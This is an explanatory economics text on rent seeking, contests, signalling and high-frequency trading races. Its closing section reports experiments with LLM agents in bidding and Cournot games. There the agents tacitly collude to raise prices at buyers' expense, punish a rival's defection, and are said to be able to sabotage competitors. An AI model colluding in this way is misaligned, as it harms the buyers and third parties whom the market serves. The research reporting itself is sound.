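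| Form of rivalry | Price | Sellers' joint gain | Buyers' gain | Effort used up | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (monopoly) | 6 | 36 | 18 | 0 | 54 |
| Cournot competition | 4 | 32 | 32 | 0 | 64 |
| Price competition | 0 | 0 | 72 | 0 | 72 |
| Tullock contest for the licence | 6 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| All-pay contest for the licence | 6 | 0 | 18 | 36 | 18 |

Sellers earn nothing in either case, but total surplus is 72 under price competition and 18 in the all-pay contest. When a seller cuts its price, its customers keep the difference, and some people buy who would otherwise have gone without. A rival that loses those customers has spent nothing trying to win them. In the all-pay contest, both sellers lose what they spent, nobody receives it, and buyers still pay 6.

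### Whose losses count

If only the sellers count, the price war and the all-pay contest are both costly conflicts by Clifton's test. Sellers in the price war would rather charge 6 and keep 18 each. Sellers in the all-pay contest would rather toss a coin for the licence, which would also give each of them 18 on average. The sellers lose as much in the price war as in the all-pay contest and twice as much as in the Tullock contest, but society gets twice as much from the price war as from the Tullock contest.

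Rent dissipation D can be misleading in the same way. If the sellers record their discounts as money spent on winning customers, they have spent 36 on a market worth 36, so D is 1. If D includes only resources that the sellers use up, it is 0 for the price war and 1 for the all-pay contest.

If we count buyers as well as sellers, the price war is Pareto efficient. Total surplus is already as large as it can be, so nobody can gain without someone else losing. The all-pay contest is still not Pareto efficient, because awarding the licence by coin toss would make both sellers better off without affecting buyers.

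But counting buyers also changes how we judge a monopoly that nobody is fighting over. Buyers would gain 54 if the price fell from 6 to zero, and the monopolist would lose 36. If buyers paid the monopolist 45 to cut the price, both sides would be 9 better off. Where buyers can organise such a payment, the monopoly is inefficient, and it counts as conflict if conflict means any outcome off the Pareto frontier. Where they can't, no available change helps both sides, and the Pareto criterion can't rank the monopoly against the price war. Total surplus can rank them, but only by assuming that a unit of money is worth the same to everyone, which is partly a judgement about fairness.

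### Turning waste into a transfer

The government could auction the licence and charge only the winner. Two sellers who each value the licence at 36 would bid up to 36 for it, so they would again earn nothing. The treasury would receive 36 and buyers would gain 18, for a total of 54. If the government instead gave the licence to the seller that promised buyers the lowest price, and enforced the promise, competition would lower the price to zero and raise total surplus to 72. Total surplus can therefore be 18, 54 or 72, even though the sellers earn nothing in each case.

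Richard Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, used this reasoning to defend a proposal to auction television licences. At the time, the American regulator held hearings and chose the applicant who seemed likely to serve the public interest best. Supporters of auctions mostly argued that the public should receive the value of the airwaves. Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, added that an auction would replace the resources used up in the hearings with a payment. He recognised that applicants might spend resources on rigging the auction, up to the amount they would otherwise have to pay, but thought severe penalties could deter such rigging at little cost. People may also compete for a share of the treasury's 36, as Krueger said of officials' bribes.

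### Does the contest use up the whole prize?

In this market, the rivals waste 18 in the Tullock contest and 36 in the all-pay contest, so an estimate of the harm depends on how much of the prize they spend. Posner assumed that they spend all of it, because firms keep spending to become the monopolist until the expected profit is gone. He also assumed that the resources they use don't become more expensive as more firms want them, so everything the firms spend is a cost to society. The total cost of a monopoly is then the loss from prevented trades plus all of the monopoly profit. Here that is 18 + 36 = 54, which leaves the 18 in the last row of the table.

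Posner's assumption matters most for mild monopolies. If the price rises from zero to 1, sellers earn 11 and the loss from prevented trades is 0.5. Adding the profit to that loss makes the estimated cost 23 times as large. Arnold Harberger had estimated the loss from prevented trades in American manufacturing at no more than 0.1% of national product. Posner applied the same method to that estimate and got a total of 3.4%.

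He then rejected this figure. Harberger had looked for monopolies among firms with unusually high profits, but if Posner was right, firms had already spent those profits on becoming monopolies. The estimates also depend on what economists assume about demand. Kamerschen largely followed Harberger's method but assumed that industries charged the full monopoly price, and he found losses as high as 6%, according to Cowling and Mueller (1978).

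Posner used studies of prices instead. He took regulated air fares to be 66% above the competitive level and put the total cost at 20% of the airlines' revenue, which is too low on his own assumptions. With that markup, monopoly profit is 40% of revenue and the loss from prevented trades is about another 20%, for a total of about 60%. The figures in the 1974 draft match the profit minus this loss, when the two should have been added. Correcting them would strengthen his main conclusion, that regulation costs more than private monopoly (1.7% of national product against 0.6%), because the error is largest where the markup is largest. The abstract of the published version, *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (Posner, 1975), describes the estimates as highly tentative.

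His assumption also reverses a familiar defence of price discrimination. A monopolist who could charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay would sell all 12 units and earn 72. No trade would be lost, so total surplus would be as high as under price competition. But the monopoly would then be worth 72, and an all-pay contest for it would, on average, use up the entire surplus.

Posner defended the assumption that firms together spend as much as the monopoly is worth by arguing that almost anyone can apply for a patent or a television licence, or campaign for a law. In his example, ten firms with an equal chance of winning a monopoly worth $1 million each spend $100,000. Nine get nothing, and the winner appears to have gained $1 million for only $100,000. He thought the costs had mostly gone unnoticed because they lay in failed lobbying campaigns and rejected applications. Under Tullock's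 formula with m = 1, ten firms would spend $900,000 in total, so the assumption is nearly right, but two firms would spend only $500,000.

Rogerson (1979), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, showed that firms also keep part of the prize when some can compete more cheaply than others. Suppose one firm already has a lobbying office and any other firm must pay 8 to open one. In a Tullock contest between two firms for a licence worth 36, each gains 9 before the cost of an office, so a second firm enters. A third firm would reduce each firm's gain to 4, which is less than the cost of an office, so it stays out. The two firms together spend 26, including the 8 for the new office, and keep the other 10, of which 9 goes to the firm that already had an office. Rogerson adds that when a government reassigns a franchise periodically, the current holder may have an advantage at the next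 hearing, which also preserves some of the rent.

Posner's second assumption can fail too. If only a few lobbyists have the right contacts, competition for their services raises their fees. A lobbyist who would have done the work for 2 but receives 5 gains 3, and that 3 is a transfer from the firm to the lobbyist.

In *Rent Seeking*, Pasour doubts that anyone can measure the waste. Lobbyists know neither the value of the favour they want nor their chances of getting it, so he sees no reason to expect them to spend exactly what it is worth. He also argues that the cost of a choice depends on what the decision-maker expected from the alternatives. An outsider can't observe those expectations, so an economist who calls the choice wasteful is substituting his own standard of value for the decision-maker's.

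This objection is stronger against some comparisons in the market example than others. Preferring the price war to the monopoly requires weighing the buyers' gain against the sellers' loss, but preferring a coin toss to the all-pay contest requires no such weighing, because the sellers would choose the coin toss themselves. An observer does have to know that the effort was worthless in itself, and the laboratory subjects who paid to compete for a prize of zero are a reason for caution about assuming this.

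Competition for the rents may continue inside the firm that wins the licence. *New and Larger Costs of Monopoly and Tariffs*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes how a monopoly's shareholders, managers and employees negotiate over how to divide its rents. Their agreements often limit competition within the firm, which lowers productivity. Assigning the licence by coin toss would prevent firms from competing for it, but would not stop these groups from negotiating over the rents.

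### The same motives under different rules

The sellers always want as much profit as they can get, and the rules determine whether they pursue it by lowering prices or by lobbying. James Buchanan made this argument in general terms in a 1980 essay, *Rent Seeking and Profit Seeking* (reprinted as Buchanan, 2008). He writes that the behaviour economists call rent seeking has always existed, and that it became more important because institutional changes opened up opportunities that people had not had in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

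When anyone may enter a market, people looking for profit move resources to where buyers want them, and others soon copy them, so the profit doesn't last. When the state limits the number of sellers, newcomers can't add to the supply, so people put the same effort into obtaining one of the permitted places. Buchanan called the first "profit seeking" and the second "rent seeking". Econlib points out that the term "rent seeking" is misleading. If someone earns $150,000 and would stay in the job for $130,000, economists call the other $20,000 a rent, but they don't call asking for a raise rent seeking.

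If Buchanan is right, we can't recognise waste by looking for greed. Pasour argues against Tullock's suggestion that we can identify harmful redistribution by its motive. A minimum wage has much the same effects whether or not its supporters are selfish, and most supporters of a policy have several motives at once.

The licensed monopolist's customers pay voluntarily, and each of them gains from the purchase. The harm comes from the rule that keeps the other seller out. The example therefore doesn't support as sharp a line between markets and politics as the economist Donald Boudreaux draws in *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2017), a blog post about Buchanan's essay. He writes that people in markets earn profits only through voluntary payments, for instance by building a better mousetrap, whereas in politics they typically take other people's mousetraps.

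Private firms can also waste resources without asking the state for anything, as when cartel members advertise to win each other's customers. Knowing whether an activity takes place in a market or in politics is therefore not enough to classify it.

### Three questions about effort

One way to judge whether effort is wasteful is to ask whether it uses resources up or transfers them, whether it creates value for anyone outside the contest, and whether it merely moves customers from one seller to another.

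Effort is wasteful to the extent that the resources it uses up are worth more than the value it creates. The first question identifies the resources, and the second identifies the value. The third prevents double counting, because a seller who gains 10 by taking customers from a rival who loses 10 has created no value. Moving customers is harmless by itself, since a price cut may move every customer in town without using up any resources.

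A bribe is a transfer, so it doesn't in itself reduce total surplus. If an official takes non-refundable bribes for the licence and gives it to the higher briber, he collects 36 on average and total surplus is 54. But Posner agrees with Krueger that people will then compete to become the official. If two candidates for his post compete in a Tullock contest with m = 1, they use up 18 and total surplus falls to 36. If they compete in an all-pay auction, total surplus falls to 18, as it did when the sellers spent real resources on the licence.

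The three questions apply only to effort, so they leave out any harm from the prize itself. Even if the official gave the licence away, its holder would charge 6 and buyers would miss trades worth 18.

A prize may also cause very little waste if spending can't help anyone win it. Posner notes that labour unions with high wages had traditionally admitted people on grounds such as being white or the son of a member. Outsiders couldn't meet these conditions, so they had little reason to spend resources trying to get in.

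Lobbying usually uses up resources, but it can produce something worth more. Pasour cites Jagdish Bhagwati's example of a lobby for free trade, which does good if the trade is worth more to society than the resources the lobby spends. In the market example, suppose a buyers' group spends 10 on a campaign to abolish the licence. If the campaign succeeds, price competition raises total surplus from 54 to 72, so society is 8 better off after paying for the campaign. If the campaign costs 20, society is 2 worse off. The buyers might still think it worthwhile, because they gain 54, including 36 that comes from the monopolist.

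### Advertising and better service

Suppose the two sellers agree to charge 6 but not to limit their advertising, and each one's share of the customers equals its share of the advertising. They then compete in a Tullock contest for 36. Each spends 9 and still sells 3 units, the same as if neither had advertised. Advertising only moves customers between the sellers, so the 18 spent on it reduces total surplus from 54 to 36.

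People can also learn from advertising about a product they would want. If the same spending of 18 increases the number of buyers by half, the sellers sell 9 units at 6 and earn 54, and buyers gain 27. After subtracting the cost of the advertising, total surplus is 63, 9 more than without it. The sellers spend the same amount in both cases, so an observer would need to know where the customers came from to tell the cases apart.

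Posner used the first kind of advertising to explain why some studies had found more advertising in industries with few firms, although he was not convinced that the finding would hold up. A cartel can easily agree on a level of advertising and detect cheating. But a member that cheats with a successful campaign may gain a more lasting advantage than from a price cut, because rivals find it harder to respond to a campaign immediately. The cartel therefore keeps its price high, and its members spend the profit competing for each other's customers.

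Competition through better service often falls between these extremes. When the American regulator kept air fares high, airlines competed by offering passengers more comfort, and Posner judged from their profits and share prices that they earned only an ordinary return. Suppose that the price in the market example can't go below 6 and that the sellers compete by adding service until each unit costs them 6. If buyers don't value the service, they gain 18 and the sellers earn nothing, as in the all-pay contest. If buyers value it at 3 per unit, they buy 9 units and gain 40.5.

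The buyers get more than the 18 they would get at the same price without service, but the sellers have given up 36 to provide a benefit of 22.5. Posner conceded that his estimate of the cost of airline regulation was not all waste, because the service had some value to passengers. But he argued that this value must be smaller than the cost, since otherwise the airlines would have offered the service without high fares.

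### Research races

Suppose nobody can sell the product until someone invents it, and the inventor gets a patent worth 36. If two laboratories spend a total of 36 racing for it, D is 1 and total surplus is 18, as in the all-pay contest for a licence. In the licence contest, though, the market already existed, and the government could have had a surplus of 72 by letting both sellers in. Without research there would be no product and no surplus, so the patent race creates 18, and more once the patent expires and others can sell the product.

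Pasour applies the same reasoning to entrepreneurs in general. He writes that when someone introduces a new product and charges a monopoly price, the alternative for the time being is no product at all, so it is wrong to compare the outcome with perfect competition. If two sellers each had to recover the cost of inventing the product, neither would want to invent it if the price would then fall to zero. *The Lawful Acquisition and Exercise of Monopoly Power* (Evans and Hylton, 2008) finds this trade-off in American antitrust law, which lets firms acquire market power and charge high prices because the prospect of doing so rewards risky investment.

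Laboratories can still spend too much on a race, but a second laboratory can be worth having because it may succeed where the first fails. Suppose each spends 9, independently succeeds with probability ½, and has an even chance of the patent if both succeed. One laboratory creates an expected surplus of 0.5 × 54 − 9 = 18. With two, the chance of getting the product rises to ¾, and the expected surplus is 0.75 × 54 − 18 = 22.5.

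If each laboratory succeeds with probability 0.9, one laboratory alone creates an expected surplus of 39.6. Adding a second raises the chance that at least one succeeds only from 90% to 99% and lowers the expected surplus to 35.5. The second still joins the race because it spends 9 and can expect 17.8 from the patent. Of that 17.8, 14.6 comes from cases in which the first laboratory would have won the patent if the second had stayed out. The third question is meant to detect this kind of transfer.

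Posner traces this concern to Arnold Plant, who complained in 1934 that patents draw too many resources into invention. But without patents, inventors would waste more resources on keeping their methods secret, and that secrecy would slow the spread of knowledge. Posner compares patents to laws against theft, which spare people some of the expense of protecting their property.

### Signalling

A signal is a costly action taken to convince others of a quality they can't see. A student may take a difficult exam to show employers that she is able, even if she learns nothing useful from it. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, January 2026) calculates how much of the reward people use up by signaling.

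Suppose a worker of ability θ earns θ if employers recognise that ability, and reaching exam level a costs her a/θ, so the same level costs abler workers less. Frankel and Kartik study a separating equilibrium, in which workers of different ability choose different levels and employers can infer ability from the level. For this to work, nobody may gain by studying a little more to appear a little abler. Appearing one unit abler is worth 1. It requires extra study of a′(θ), the rate at which the exam level rises with ability, at a cost of a′(θ)/θ. Setting these equal gives

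a′(θ) = θ, so a(θ) = θ²/2.

The cost to the worker is a/θ = θ/2, half her reward. A worker with ability 10 reaches level 50 at a cost of 5 and keeps 5. If she tried to pass for a worker with ability 12, she would need level 72 at a cost of 7.2 and would keep only 4.8.

In general, let the reward rise by β% when perceived ability rises by 1%, and let the cost of any given signal fall by σ% when true ability rises by 1%. (This β has nothing to do with the cost exponent in the Tullock contest.) The fraction of the reward that signalling uses up is

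W = β / (β + σ).

In the example, β and σ are both 1. If rewards rise more steeply, so that β = 2, people use up two-thirds of the reward. If σ is 3 and β is 1, they use up a quarter, because less able workers find the signal so hard to produce that abler workers need little of it to stand out.

Making the exam harder for everyone doesn't change W. If every level cost twice as much to reach, the worker with an ability of 10 would stop at level 25 and still pay 5. But in a Tullock contest, more steeply rising costs reduce the share of the prize that players use up. Frankel and Kartik infer that making college entrance tests easier or harder for everyone may not reduce the waste, but that giving able students a greater relative advantage would. They add that this could fail if skill at taking tests differs from ability.

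They also consider tournaments, in which the prize goes to whoever seems most able. With N entrants, one prize, abilities spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and σ = 1, W is (N−1)/N, which is also the value of D in a Tullock contest with m = 1. More entrants or fewer prizes always increase the waste. As the number of similar entrants grows without limit, their total spending approaches the full value of the prizes, as Posner assumed for monopolies.

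On the first question, all this effort uses up resources. If employers would get the same work from any applicant, it also only changes who gets the job. But employers can often use the information. In Frankel and Kartik's model of hiring, a firm that knows a worker's ability can choose how much to invest in her. If her output, net of the cost of this investment, equals the square of her ability (β = 2), and σ is also 2, signalling uses up half the reward.

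Let average ability be 10. If nobody signals, firms invest as if every worker were average and produce 100 per worker. If workers signal and ability has a standard deviation of 5, firms can tell workers apart and produce 125 per worker on average, but signalling uses up half of that. The remaining 62.5 is less than 100, so society would be better off without the exam. If the standard deviation is 15, firms produce 325 per worker on average, and the 162.5 left after signalling is more than 100, so society is better off with the exam, even though W is a half in both cases.

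The firms in this model compete for workers until they make no profit, so the whole benefit of the exam goes to the workers who take it. The second question therefore has to cover any gain that isn't another contestant's loss. If it were taken literally, to cover only value outside the contest, this benefit would be left out.

W compares signalling with a world in which employers learn everyone's ability without using any resources. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that this is unachievable, so W also differs from the amount that better rules could save. They also leave out anything students learn while preparing, and equilibria in which people of different ability choose the same signal. Such equilibria can use fewer resources, but employers then learn less about the people they hire.

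## Speed races between trading algorithms

High-frequency trading firms use fast computers to buy and sell shares and other securities. They usefully offer to trade with investors who want to buy or sell immediately. They also race one another to trade at prices that have just gone out of date, spending resources to win money from other traders. Their algorithms are specialised programs rather than language models.

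### How an old quote becomes a prize

Suppose a fund that tracks an American share index is worth $100.00 a share. A trading firm posts two standing offers, or quotes, on an exchange, one to buy 1,000 shares at $99.99 and one to sell 1,000 at $100.01. Investors can therefore trade immediately, and the firm earns about a cent a share when they do. The gap between the two prices, here two cents, is the spread.

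Now the price of index futures jumps in Chicago, and every trading firm can see that the fund is worth $100.10. For a moment the offer to sell at $100.01 is still open. The firm that posted it sends a cancellation, while other firms' algorithms send orders to buy. The exchange processes these messages one at a time, in order of arrival. The firm loses nothing if its cancellation arrives first, but if a buy order does, the buyer gains nine cents a share, or $90, at the firm's expense, and the other messages fail. Economists call this latency arbitrage, latency being the delay between an event and the response to it, and traders call it sniping.

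The news was already public, so the winner hasn't discovered anything. If it beats the next firm by 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), the exchange's price becomes accurate 10 microseconds sooner. Hardly anyone could make a better decision because of that, but the winner gets the whole $90. A trader who works out from research that a company is in trouble also profits from other people's outdated quotes, but her trades bring new information into the price.

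### Why faster machines don't remove the prize

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that the exchanges' own rules create the prize. Exchanges treat time as continuous and handle orders one by one, so one order would still be first even if every firm had identical equipment and saw the news at the same instant. They found that competition had raised the speed needed to win these prizes without making them smaller or rarer.

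Firms that post quotes cover their losses from sniping by widening the spread, so investors bear the cost. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, build on a model of how wide the spread becomes. Write h for half the spread and J for the size of a jump in the fund's value. Suppose that for every i trades with ordinary investors, a quote faces q traders with private information and r public jumps that set off a race. The spread then settles where

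i · h = (q + r) · (J − h).

The left side is what investors pay, and the right side is what better-informed or faster traders can take. If i = 90, q = 8, r = 2 and J is 10 cents, then h is 1 cent. For each share on offer, investors pay 90 cents in total. Traders with private information take 72 cents of this, and the two races are worth the other 18 cents.

Suppose six firms are equally fast. The firm that posts the quote cancels in time in one race out of six, so it loses 15 of the 18 cents and keeps 3. Each of the other five wins one race in six and also gains 3. If all six buy machines that are twice as fast, they still win equally often and investors still pay the 18 cents. But a firm that didn't upgrade would lose every race and would only break even if it posted the same quotes.

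### Finding the losers of a race

Researchers had struggled to measure these races because ordinary market data record only messages that change the list of open quotes. A buy order that arrives too late doesn't change the list, so it isn't recorded. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* compares this to seeing the winner of a race but not the losers.

Aquilina and colleagues instead used the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including the replies sent when a trader was too late. The data, which Britain's financial regulator obtained from the exchange, cover 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, for the 350 large companies in the FTSE 350 index.

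Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market. At least one had to be trying to trade against a quote, while the others could be trying to trade or cancel. At least one had to succeed and at least one had to fail. The participants also had to act at the same time, which was the hardest condition to define. The researchers treated two messages as simultaneous if the second came too soon to be a response to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message, and the fastest traders needed another 29 to react to the result, so the window averaged about 200 microseconds and never exceeded 500.

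By this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The average share's races lasted a combined 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22% of trading by value. Chance can't explain this many races. If messages had arrived at random, two that could have formed a race would have come within 500 microseconds of each other fewer than four times a day.

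In about 4% of races, the losing message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers put it behind the winner. The contest is therefore very decisive, but not quite an all-pay auction. The leading firms were also closely matched, with six of them accounting for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses.

The average race was worth about £2. With 71,000 races a day, the total was roughly £132,000 a day, or £42 for every £1 million traded. Aquilina and colleagues call this cost a tax on trading. At the same rate, the tax comes to about £60 million a year for all British share trading, and to $4.8 billion for share trading worldwide in 2018.

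These figures depend on how close together two messages must be to count as a race.

| Longest gap allowed | Races per FTSE 100 share per day | Share of all trading by value | Cost per £1 million traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | £20 |
| Too short for a response (main estimate) | 537 | 21% | £42 |
| 500 microseconds | 720 | 35% | £60 |
| 3,000 microseconds | 800 | 44% | £74 |

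The last two rows also use a stricter definition of a failed order. The lowest and highest costs imply worldwide totals of $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion. Both totals assume that a rate measured in London in 2015 holds in countries whose exchanges work differently, and they leave out futures, bonds and currencies, which firms trade in similar ways.

### The prize is not the spending

The $4.8 billion is an estimate of the size of the prize. Aquilina and colleagues did not measure what firms spend on speed, so we can't calculate rent dissipation D from their figures.

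Firms spend heavily on speed. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) mentions a $300 million private project completed in 2010, and firms also pay for microwave links, undersea cables, specialised hardware and highly skilled staff. But the total could be well below the prize or close to it. In the example with six firms, if each spends 1 of its 3 cents on speed, D is a third and the firms keep 12 cents as profit. If each spends all 3, D is 1 and they keep nothing, though investors still pay the same 18 cents.

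Contest theory gives only a rough estimate of how much firms would spend. Under Tullock's formula with m = 1, six equal firms would together spend five-sixths of the prize, or $4 billion out of $4.8 billion. Free entry would raise that total, while a lasting advantage for one firm would lower it.

Some of the spending is a transfer rather than waste, by the earlier test. Exchanges sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers close to their own, and whatever they charge above their costs is a transfer from traders to exchanges. The engineers' time does count as waste. Wider spreads may also discourage some investors from trading, which would be a loss that neither the prize nor the spending includes.

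### The case for fast traders

According to Romero, defenders of high-frequency trading say it makes markets more efficient and more liquid, meaning that investors can trade quickly and cheaply, while critics worry that it destabilises markets and favours those who can afford the equipment.

The defenders are right that automation has helped investors. Aquilina and colleagues accept that trading costs clearly fell as computers replaced people on trading floors. But according to the studies they cite, most of the fall came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were racing over microseconds. It is therefore weak evidence about the value of the latest increases in speed.

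Fast traders also keep prices consistent across markets. When a share trades on a dozen exchanges, somebody has to buy it where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive. In the London data, race trades pushed prices in the right direction. Ten seconds after a race trade in a FTSE 100 share, the price had moved an average of 0.051% in the direction of the trade, compared with 0.032% after other trades. This is a good reason to want somebody to trade on public news quickly, but a much weaker reason to want the winner to be a few microseconds faster, because the runner-up was about to make the same trade.

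The same firms often both supply quotes and take them in races. Two of the six leading firms supplied 31% of the quotes that others took in races and did 22% of the taking. The other four supplied 11% and did 57% of the taking. Classing each firm as either useful or predatory would hide this mixture.

Their equipment would be just as hard to classify. A firm that posts quotes needs speed to cancel them in time, but it can use the same machines to snipe at other firms' quotes. The six leading firms tried to cancel in about 35% of the races in which their own quotes were at risk, compared with less than 8% for everyone else. Speed gave them only limited protection. Their quotes still lost an average of 0.017% of the value traded in races, compared with 0.019% for slower firms.

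Aquilina and colleagues judge that the cost is too small for ordinary households to worry about when they save for retirement, although it adds up for large investors.

### Replacing the race with an auction

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions, for example every tenth of a second, instead of trading continuously. The exchange would collect the orders that arrive during each interval, then carry out every trade at the single price at which supply equals demand. Arriving early in the interval would give an order no priority.

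In the example of the index fund, the firm could cancel its old quote at any time before the interval ended. Rivals that could react 100 microseconds sooner would benefit only if the news came in the last 100 microseconds, one-thousandth of the interval. Even then, several rivals would want the same 1,000 shares and would bid the price up towards $100.10. Since all trades happen at one price, the firm with the old quote would get nearly the full value of its shares. The rivals would compete on price, like firms bidding for a licence at an auction instead of lobbying for it.

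If nobody can profit from a race, r drops out of the equation for the spread, which becomes

i · h = q · (J − h).

With the same numbers as before, h falls from 1 cent to 0.82 cents, so the spread narrows by about 18%. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the equivalent saving in the London data at 17%. That figure is a prediction from the model, not a measurement from an exchange that switched to batch auctions, and it leaves out any harm to investors from waiting up to a tenth of a second to trade.

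Of the 18 cents that the firms had been racing for, investors would keep about 16.5 through the narrower spread, however much the firms had spent on speed. The other 1.5 would go to traders with private information, who would get slightly better quotes. If the same trades take place as before, these are only transfers, and total surplus rises by whatever the firms stop spending on speed. That is 6 cents if each had spent 1 and 18 if each had spent 3. The benefit to society therefore depends on spending that nobody has measured.

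In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish and colleagues predicted that batching would also increase the number of shares on offer near the market price, making sudden, brief price collapses less likely. They also argued that continuous trading is designed as if computers were infinitely fast, while batching allows for the time they need.

But Aquilina and colleagues point out that firms that profit from speed have a strong incentive to preserve the present rules, and regulators have not reached a broad consensus on what to do. Several exchanges have proposed a smaller change called a speed bump. The version the Chicago Stock Exchange proposed in 2016 would briefly delay orders that trade against an existing quote, giving the quote's owner time to cancel it. An ordinary investor's order would also be delayed, and the quote might be gone by the time it got through.

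## AI agents in contests, markets and delegated work

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can do many more kinds of work than a trading algorithm. Developers turn it into an agent by letting it choose a series of actions towards a goal stated in words. Such an agent could use its computing time to improve a product, promote it or sabotage a competitor's. Several recent experiments have made LLM agents compete with one another. These experiments can reveal appropriation only if the agents could use their resources for something other than competing. It also matters whether what the agents spend goes to someone else, because a payment transfers resources instead of using them up.

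### A Tullock contest over network capacity

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied agents that bid for capacity on a network. The operator divides the capacity in proportion to the bids. In their two-agent example the whole capacity is worth 2 to an agent, so an agent that bids x₁ against a rival's x₂ earns

2 · x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) − x₁.

This is the payoff in a Tullock contest with m = 1 and a prize of 2. In equilibrium each agent bids 0.5, and D is 0.5. (The match depends on every unit of capacity being worth the same. If extra capacity were worth less and less, the agents would no longer be dividing a prize of fixed value.)

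The agents ran on Google's Gemini Pro, each in a separate session. When the prompt told them to maximise profit in the current round only, they played best replies and converged on the equilibrium. People in laboratory experiments usually spend more than the equilibrium amount.

A second prompt described a ten-round game and explained that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, the shares would stay the same and everyone would pay less. It also included advice to signal with a low bid, match a rival's low bid and punish a rival that took advantage. The bids fell, at one point to 0.1 and 0.2.

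| Bids | D | Payoffs | Operator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (equilibrium) | 0.5 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 (observed) | 0.15 | 0.57 and 1.13 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 (the first agent's aim) | 0.1 | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.2 |

The first agent then kept its bid at 0.1, although bidding about 0.43, its best reply to a bid of 0.2, would have earned it 0.93 in that round. It wrote in its reasoning that a steady low bid would encourage the other agent to lower its bid to 0.1 too.

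The experiment shows that these agents can carry out a plan to spend less on a contest. It is weaker evidence that they would think of the plan themselves, because the prompt contained it. When Yao and colleagues asked agents to maximise their profit over many rounds without this advice, the agents changed their actions only slowly, and their choices depended on where they started. When the prompt didn't say how many rounds mattered, their play was unstable. D therefore depended heavily on the prompt's wording, even though the value of the capacity and the rule for sharing it stayed the same.

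The network game can't be used to measure wasted effort either, because the bids go to the operator. Between the first and second rows of the table, the agents gain 0.7 and the operator loses 0.7, so total surplus stays at 2. If the bids had been hours of lobbying, the same reduction would have saved society 0.7. Yao and colleagues count only the agents' payoffs when they define the social optimum, so they treat the lower bids as an improvement.

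### Cooperation that harms buyers

Leaving out the other side of the market matters more in their second game, a Cournot competition between two agents. Each agent chooses a quantity and earns that quantity times 15 − Q, where Q is the total of both quantities. We can read the agents as sellers with no costs and 15 − Q as the price. Both began at the equilibrium quantity of 5. In the second round one cut its output to 4, the other followed, and by the fifth round each was producing 3.75, half of what a monopolist would produce.

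| Output of each | Price | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (round 1) | 5 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 3.75 (round 5) | 7.5 | 56.3 | 28.1 | 84.4 |

The agents gained about 6 and the buyers lost about 22. Nobody spent anything on appropriation in either round, so S is zero. Hammond and colleagues would classify the result as collusion.

Yao and colleagues also tested how an agent responds to a betrayal. In round 6 they made the rival raise its output to 5.625. The agent produced 5 in response, though about 4.7 would have been most profitable. The extra output cost the agent only 0.1 in profit but cost the rival 1.8, and they interpret it as punishment. When they made the rival back down to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75. A record of the agent's activity would list the extra output as ordinary production, and buyers would have welcomed it, because the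 price fell from 7.5 to about 4.4.

The paper describes the agents as putting weight on each other's payoffs, and finds that fairness is central to their written reasoning. But this weight shrank as the game neared its end and was zero in the last round, when each agent played its best reply. That looks more like a strategy for repeated play than like goodwill. With more than two agents, cooperation also depended on seeing what each of the others had done. Agents that saw only the total behaved erratically, although the total is all an agent needs to calculate its own profit.

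### The experiment that nobody has published

The network game is mathematically a Tullock contest, but Yao and colleagues didn't set out to measure how much of a prize the agents use up and had no human players for comparison. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed 15 studies that compare language models with people in strategic games and found none that covers Tullock contests or all-pay auctions. As of October 2026, no published study appears to be devoted to language models in either type of game.

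Teo predicts that such a study would find D = 0.5 for language models in a two-player contest with m = 1, compared with about 0.86 for typical human players. The reasoning is that people approximate the solution to a game with rules of thumb, so their choices differ from the theory in systematic ways, while a language model trained on textbooks that contain the solution can reproduce it. Gemini's behaviour under the one-round prompt fits this prediction.

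But if Teo is right, a result of 0.5 would show mainly that the model recognised the problem. Teo proposes checking whether the answer stays the same when the problem is reworded. An experimenter could also change the numbers. With three players and m = 0.8, for instance, the equilibrium effort is 17.8, which a model is less likely to have seen.

A much larger study, Affonso's (2026) *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including an all-pay auction, in more than 50,000 trials. An index of competitiveness ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38 across the models. But the index covers a whole category of games, so we can't convert it into a share of a prize.

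The models differed far more in how often they cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, from 1.5% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They also differed in the last of ten rounds, when defection can no longer be punished. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most of the earlier rounds but never in the last, much like the Gemini agents in the Cournot game. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Affonso also found that cooperation fell from 50% to 1.5% across successive small models from OpenAI, while it rose from 8% to 57% across Google's. A value of D measured with one company's model therefore may not hold for another company's model, or for the same company's next one.

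### Colonel Blotto

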